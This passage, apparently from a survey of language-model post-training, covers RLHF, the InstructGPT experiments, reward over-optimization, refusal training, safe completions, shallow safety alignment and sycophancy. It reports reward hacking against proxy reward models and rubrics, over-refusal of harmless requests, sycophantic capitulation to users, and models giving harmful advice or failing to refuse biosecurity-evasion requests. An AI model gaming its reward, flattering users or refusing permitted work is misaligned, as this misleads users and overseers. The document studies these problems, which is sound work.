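Olmo 3's developers ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues found that the last stage brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. They also published scores for each stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including a version with about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning:

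| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Open-ended requests, compared by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The open-ended score rose by 9.5 points with DPO, then lost all of that gain as reinforcement learning continued, even though most other scores improved. Repeated runs of that test differ by only about 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes, and training on one signal can evidently undo gains from another.

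The developers of GLM-5 trained it first on reasoning, then on tasks that involve using tools, and last on general conversation. For conversation, they combined three signals because each has a weakness. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output a single number give steady scores, but the language model more easily learns to exploit superficial patterns in them. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores are less consistent. The developers also included answers by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text drifted towards wordy, formulaic prose. A final stage used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that had weakened during the earlier stages.

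DeepSeek has gone further and dropped single-number reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the same model to write answers and grade them against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its grading, and the developers report needing only a small, varied set of human annotations. They trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them into one. To do this, they had the combined model generate text and trained it to move its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

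People now judge far fewer individual answers than they did for InstructGPT, and more of their influence comes from writing rubrics and principles and choosing the model that judges answers. This shift could help speakers of languages with few labelers, if the judge model works well in those languages. It could also spread one model's blind spots to every language.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

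Reinforcement learning finds answers that score well, including some that score higher than they should. With enough training, these wrongly scored answers begin to dominate. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the model exploits a specific flaw in the scoring. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

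*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracked the effect with InstructGPT's reward model instead of human ratings, which would have been very expensive. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. Next, they trained a language model against one of the proxies and checked its answers with the original reward model. As training went on, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the original's rose at first, leveled off and then fell.

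The gain in true score fitted a simple curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain reaches its peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7, drops to 0.98 at d = 5 and is gone by d = 7.4. Beyond that, the model would be worse than before training, although its proxy score might be the highest yet.

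Random error in the reward model explains part of this. If the error varies as much as the real quality of answers does, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average. But as Gao and colleagues point out, if random error were the only problem, the true score would still rise with the proxy score, so something else must cause the fall. One likely cause is that the model drifts towards answers unlike any in the rankings, where the reward model has never been corrected. For example, if labelers preferred longer answers because they were more complete, a reward model that learned to favor length rather than completeness will give high scores to padding.

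DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

AI judges have this problem too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) followed a language model trained against a judge that reasons before it decides, which the researchers had trained for the job. On a separate scale like the one used to rate chess players, the language model rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. By that stage, a model trained against an untrained version of the same judge had 542. The judge most accurate on a fixed set of answers was not always the best one to train against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement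 Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with rubrics, which can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to them. The damage comes partly from judges that misapply the rubric and partly from rubrics that leave out things that matter.

One defence is a KL penalty, which limits how far the model drifts from the starting model, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty for reasoning tasks to speed up learning. Removing it is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because a correct answer is still correct however far the model has drifted.

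More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, and confirmed its shape in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons:

gain ∝ √( min(log M, K) )

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Drifting beyond the limit set by log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimization, so a developer with few comparisons should stop sooner.

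Reward models also seem to need a minimum number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. If about 4% of InstructGPT's ranked prompts were non-English, as in its data overall, then some 1,300 prompts covered at least 20 languages, or about 65 each. Each prompt gave 6 to 36 overlapping comparisons, so most of those languages would have had fewer than 2,000. The reward model's ability to judge answers in a language such as Swahili therefore probably came from training on answers in English.

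## What the InstructGPT experiments found

OpenAI had used RLHF for narrower tasks, such as summarizing, before Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the whole range of requests that customers send to a language model. They measured helpfulness, truthfulness, harm and lost abilities in the same models, so their results show how far a gain in one carries over to the others.

### The models and the test

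The researchers tuned GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and compared these versions:

| Version | What it had beyond GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nothing |
| Prompted GPT-3 | Text before each request, with worked examples, to make GPT-3 follow instructions |
| SFT | Training on the contractors' demonstrations |
| FLAN and T0 versions (175 billion only) | Training on about a million converted research examples each |
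| PPO | SFT, then reinforcement learning against the reward model |
| InstructGPT | The same as PPO, with pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning |

Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out text for prompted GPT-3, and they kept the version that led to the highest reward-model score.

The 3,196 test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. The contractors who had produced the training data also judged the answers. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also compared the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

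Customers never used exactly the models in the paper. OpenAI said in its announcement that the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback by a "slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post, identifies the deployed versions as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 and argues that their training was not technically RLHF. Later studies that tested "InstructGPT" through OpenAI's service therefore do not directly check the paper's results.

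### Helpfulness

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of prompted GPT-3 71%. GPT-3 therefore did poorly partly because it failed to recognize requests, which an hour's work on a prompt could partly fix. The results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain InstructGPT's lead.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model still lacked the larger one's abilities. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible next sentence, it scored 55% to GPT-3's 78%. Labelers probably preferred it because it did what the customer asked. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. Reinforcement learning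 for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Both tuning stages improved labelers' ratings. Labelers rated prompted GPT-3 above plain GPT-3, SFT above prompted GPT-3, and the models with reinforcement learning above SFT. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest SFT model 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the FLAN version and 27% for the T0 version.

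InstructGPT also hedged too much and accepted false premises. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to prefer hedging. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had few examples from which to learn to reject one. The researchers chose both examples to show mistakes, and did not measure how common such mistakes were.

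### Truthfulness

In tasks such as summarizing, an answer should contain only information from the text supplied. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers to such requests, and InstructGPT in 21%. The results table in OpenAI's announcement gives 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the SFT model. Instruction tuning alone therefore reduced invention more than the full procedure did, and reinforcement learning seems to have brought some of it back. Answer length may matter, because contractors' demonstrations for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a short answer leaves little room for invention. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall.

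Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They first wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the conference version of the paper. They thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human raters found a small but significant improvement, except at 1.3 billion parameters, where InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3.

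The test's creators had picked some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could make any other model look better by comparison. Leaving those questions out reduced the improvement by only a couple of percentage points.

A truthfulness score can also rise because a model gives less information. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Automatic scoring rated 82% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers as true, but only 49% as both true and informative. For GPT-3, the figures were 57% and 23%. Even if the scoring was generous, about a third of InstructGPT's answers were true but uninformative.

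### Toxicity that depends on the instruction

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 5,000 openings of sentences, such as "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so", and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier called Perspective. They included many more toxic openings than ordinary text would contain, so the scores are higher than they would be in normal use. Each opening came with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, or with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the largest models:

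| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was 16% lower. When told to be offensive, it scored 40% higher than GPT-3. The 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512, about twice as high as GPT-3 at that size, while the two were nearly equal at 1.3 billion parameters. InstructGPT wrote very toxic text on request even when the text it was asked to continue was harmless.

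GPT-3 barely responded to instructions to be respectful and responded only a little to instructions to be abusive, while InstructGPT responded to both. The main effect of tuning was therefore to give the person writing the prompt more control over toxicity, and whether that makes the model safer depends on who that person is. OpenAI's announcement warned about misuse, but its results table gave only the scores from the respectful condition (0.233 for GPT-3 and 0.196 for InstructGPT) and didn't mention that the models had been told to be respectful.

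Labelers checked the first two conditions by rating continuations of 1,729 openings, and their ratings showed the same pattern. They rated the SFT model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, possibly because it wrote very short or broken text. The result for offensive instructions comes only from the automatic classifier. The researchers measured toxicity only in English.

In response to customers' prompts, GPT-3 and InstructGPT produced sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse at similar rates, which were too low for the researchers to detect a difference between the models.

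### Bias

The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences, rescaled to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the model assigns both sentences equal probability, H is 1, which counts as unbiased. If it assigns all the probability to one sentence, H is 0. An 80% to 20% split gives 0.72.

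Without an instruction, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models had almost the same average entropy. InstructGPT scored 0.737 and GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender, a set of 120 sentence pairs about gender and occupations. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,508 pairs covering more groups, they scored 0.413 and 0.410. InstructGPT looked more biased when it was instructed to be respectful. Its entropy on CrowS-Pairs fell to 0.243, about what a 96% to 4% split between the two sentences in a pair would give, while GPT-3's was 0.362.

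This is weak evidence that InstructGPT was more prejudiced, because a model that always preferred the sentence that goes against the stereotype would also have an entropy near 0. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their tuned models were more certain of their choices whether or not the choice was a stereotype. Still, tuning did not improve the models' results on this measure. Li and colleagues, who used a different dataset and a more direct test of stereotypes, also found that training on general preferences does not guarantee less bias.

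### Training for helpfulness, testing for harmlessness

The toxicity results follow from how the labelers ranked answers. During training they put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Labelers could then prefer a more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly more harmful, and not about a high-stakes topic such as medical or legal advice.

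The reward model learned only from the first set of rankings. Suppose a user asked for an insulting poem, and one answer was insulting while another was polite. Under the training instructions, the insulting poem should usually rank higher because it is what the user wanted, so a model trained to increase its reward would learn to write such poems when asked. The evaluation then penalized the model for this behavior.

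The training prompts suggest that InstructGPT's politeness had the same origin. Only about 0.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit safety constraint, such as a request to avoid offensive language, while 26% contained some other constraint. With so few chances to learn respectfulness as a separate skill, the model probably learned to satisfy whatever constraint a prompt contained, whether it was "be respectful" or "be offensive".

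The same tendency appeared with an openly harmful request about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave advice that included bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3 wrote more questions of the same kind, so it was harmless only because it failed to answer. The researchers described following harmful instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

The researchers had not yet trained InstructGPT to refuse requests, because whether a text does harm depends on how it is used. Toxic sentences, for example, can help someone build a better toxicity detector. Early in the project, labelers marked answers as "potentially harmful", but the researchers stopped asking for this judgment because it required too much guessing about what customers would do with the text.

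### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at several academic tests. SQuAD has questions about a short passage, and DROP questions also require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. The scores for both measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The HellaSwag score is the share of correct choices, and the French-to-English translation score measures overlap with a reference translation. Each table cell gives the largest model's score without worked examples in the prompt, then with them.

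| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag. It also recovered about two-thirds of the loss on translation and most of the loss on SQuAD, or all of the SQuAD loss when the prompt included worked examples. On DROP without worked examples, InstructGPT's score was still little more than half of GPT-3's.

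Some of the loss on DROP may be due to the style of the model's answers. The SFT model scored only 15.8 without worked examples, but 35.9 with them, slightly more than GPT-3. If a model has learned to answer in full sentences, it can score low even when it is right, because most of its words don't match a one-word expected answer. Worked examples show it that a short answer is wanted. The loss on translation is harder to explain this way, since InstructGPT remained 3 points behind GPT-3 even with 15 examples in the prompt. Translation was also the only one of these tests that involved a language other than English.

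The remedy doubled the training time, because the researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning. They also warned that pretraining text could bring back unwanted behavior, and the smallest model's TruthfulQA results are consistent with that. By the automatic scoring, 52% of its answers were true and informative after reinforcement learning alone, but only 29% when the training included pretraining text. This may be why the smallest InstructGPT was the only one whose truthfulness did not improve.

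### Labelers' preferences and users' intentions

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that does what its users intend, but they measured what labelers preferred. The labelers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see what the answers were for. They marked the user's intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data in general as a proxy for what people want from an answer, used because nobody can write that down precisely.

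To save money, the researchers usually had only one labeler judge each comparison. Two labelers disagreed more than a quarter of the time, so many judgements would have been different with another labeler. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, so they do not undermine the 85% result. But with only one judgement per comparison, the researchers could not see where people disagreed for a reason, such as when a joke offends one group and amuses another. Training then favors whichever view is more common among the labelers.

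The researchers tested whether the results depended on which labelers they had hired. They recruited a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test for sensitivity to harmful content. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out only about three percentage points less accurately than those of the groups they were trained on.

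Both experiments make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of a few contractors. They are weaker evidence of what users prefer, because the new labelers came from the same two hiring companies and, like the original ones, judged other people's prompts. If all the labelers had misread a certain kind of request in the same way, both experiments would still have succeeded. Having customers compare answers to their own prompts would have tested users' preferences directly.

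Even customers' judgements might not reflect what end users want, because many customers were building products for other people. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those users want. The researchers claim only to have aligned a model with a specific group of people for a specific application.

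## Training models to decline harmful requests

A model trained only to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones, as InstructGPT showed when it gave advice on stealing. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, because a model trained only to avoid harm could refuse every request. Their methods differ mainly in who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, and in how highly they score refusals.

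### Separate judgements of help and harm

Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It paid crowdworkers to hold conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and to choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The reward model learned to give the less harmful reply in each red-teaming pair the higher score.

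The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The dataset became known as HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless", and Li and colleagues later tuned their four models on a public version of it. The researchers who built the dataset mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, so the judgements were noisy.

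A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. When someone asks for a robbery plan, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so a model trained only on helpfulness will pick the wrong reply. Reward models trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the balance between the two. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

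Reinforcement learning against the mixed reward model produced assistants that were helpful and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. But early versions were too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, while being helpful takes more skill. Workers also kept choosing the more harmful reply, which made red-teaming conversations worse as they went on, so the models never learned how to respond thoughtfully after the first turn. The researchers wanted the models to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to change the person's mind. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised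 others to have workers pick the best reply instead of the worst.

### Criticism and revision against written principles

Anthropic's next method used no human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, a set of red-teaming prompts, and roughly ten principles written in plain language. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades privacy and may be illegal. When they ask for a rewrite, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

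The researchers repeated this cycle of criticism and revision several times per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then trained a base model on the original prompts and only the final revisions. For reinforcement learning, they trained the reward model on AI comparisons of harmfulness and human comparisons of helpfulness.

The method depends on a model's ability to recognize harm. On an earlier set of 221 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models could pick the better reply well over 90% of the time, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. Reasoning before choosing raised the larger models' accuracy on the combined set close to that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

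The resulting assistant usually explained its objections instead of avoiding the subject. Crowdworkers found it less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human harm labels. The test instructions somewhat favored the new method, because workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the workers who produced the earlier data had rewarded evasiveness.

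A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, although Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes.

### Reasoning over a written policy

A principle such as "avoid illegal content" is too general to settle many cases, so companies have longer policies with separate rules for subjects such as weapons, privacy and sexual content. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach such policies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

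The training data starts as prompts, each with a safety category and the policy for that category. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and use the remaining examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because the model being tuned can't see the policy, it has to learn the rules to produce reasoning about them.

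Reinforcement learning follows. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that a judge model scores the answers against the policy, and those scores serve as the reward. OpenAI did not release its training data, but *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version of the approach. It describes policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding, and a training set of only about 1,000 examples.

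OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o1 and o3 models. In a later test on prompts about illicit behavior, outside reviewers rated 85% of o3's answers as safe. The test was of a finished product, so it can't show how much of the safety came from reasoning over a policy.

Under the policy for o3, the model had to decide whether to comply or refuse, so its response depended heavily on the user's apparent intention. In one case, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a material used in fireworks, then flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. Since both requests sought the same information, at least one of the responses must have been wrong.

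### Refusing harmless requests

A single word can trigger over-refusal. If a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for, a model may refuse because the request contains the word "shoplifting". Training that rewards refusals does little to correct this unless the data includes harmless requests of this kind.

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The test also includes 200 harmful prompts, and researchers report refusals for the two groups separately. The paper concluded that models were overly sensitive to particular words. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 called the question of how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful".

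Developers can easily train models on a few hundred handwritten prompts, and strong models may soon stop failing them. *OR-Bench* (2024) instead uses language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that look similar, and then to check the results. This produced about 80,000 prompts, including a harder set of around 1,000, but the models doing the checking may misjudge borderline requests.

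Both tests can miss a loss of helpfulness, because a count of refusals records a less useful answer as a success. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. On the harder OR-Bench prompts, the original models were less helpful mainly because they refused. On XSTest and the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, the loss varied by language, and much of it arose when the original models answered, but often with less practical detail.

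### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced refusal training in GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions. The method is based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intention, so the model can give a partial answer when a complete one would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives.

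In reinforcement learning, two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

reward = h × s

Here s measures how well the final answer complies with the safety policy, and h measures how helpful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, four answers to a question about how car thieves operate might compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
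|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| An overview that includes a little too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| An overview of well-known methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but gets a low total, so training encourages the model to provide whatever useful help it still can.

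The researchers also changed the policy, which had required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. Under the new policy, the model should refuse if its answer would make harm materially easier, but it may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, for example. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

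To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completions. Reviewers used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy, so the looser policy can't by itself explain the result.

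An automatic grader, which did use the policy, gave more mixed results. On a broader set of about 9,000 prompts, the model with safe completions did better when the user's intention was unclear, but slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious. The model's helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, though some of that gain occurred because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

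Safe completions also seem to make mistakes less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was newer and more capable, so other changes may have contributed. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe completions left the safety rate about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

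*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give reasons and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to add these without changing which requests a model refuses.

### How deep safety tuning goes

A refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal, because such sentences normally continue that way. Training can therefore reduce the loss a great deal by making that opening more likely, without changing the rest of the answer much.

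Qi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning often mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. They compared the predictions of tuned and base versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma at each token of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. They also found that base models became far safer when their answers began with a standard refusal phrase. If refusal depends mostly on the opening, little prevents a model from finishing a harmful answer once it has started one.

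The claim covers only two model families from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers noted that safety may be shallow or deep in ways other than position in the answer. The claim also describes what standard tuning tends to do and leaves open whether better tuning could do more.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training can suppress unsafe answers beyond their opening tokens. It compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training, and average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks designed to get past the initial refusal.

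*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful answer went on, although they were hard to detect in the ordinary text. This suggests that some failures to refuse occur even though the model has detected the harm.

Reasoning before the answer gives a model another chance to notice a problem. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that training models to reason this way produces deep alignment, but attributes remaining unsafe behavior to the base model. Safe-completion training should also help, because the reward depends on the whole answer, so a polite opening can't make up for dangerous details later.

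### Recent models

Developers now report harmful answers and over-refusal together, and some recent models have improved on both. OpenAI's September 2026 safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, includes tests of safe completions, with separate tests for users under 18 and for models acting as agents. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer requests unnecessarily.

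Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in conversations about reducing the risks of harmful behavior, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been.

Training models to refuse harmful requests can still make them refuse harmless ones, especially in technical subjects. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones.

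The most capable models now have safeguards in addition to tuning, so not all the refusals that users see come from tuning. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, mostly because of science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had since cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept those on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

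Access to a model can depend heavily on these outer safeguards, as it does for Anthropic's two current top models. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Outer safeguards can also hide a failure of tuning. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would refuse requests for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models tested in this way had refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards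 had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem.

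## Side effects on accuracy, candour and variety

Preference tuning increases whatever its judges reward, and people don't reward only accuracy. They may prefer an answer because it agrees with them, or approve a wrong one because they can't find the mistake. Some side effects come from particular datasets, and better data could prevent them. Others come from optimizing a score, so they can appear even with good data.

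### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is easiest to see when a user disputes a correct answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, which cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

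To test whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used those features to predict which answers crowdworkers preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

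A harder test used 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably score higher than corrections less often.

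A bias in the data does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model agrees with probability p. Under the best policy for a penalized reward, the same policy that DPO's derivation starts from, this probability changes by

p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

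where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In an invented case with β at 0.5, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and every correction 0.5. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 54% of the time, while one that started at 1% would reach only 2.7%. If corrections had the higher reward instead, the first model's rate would fall from 30% to 14%.

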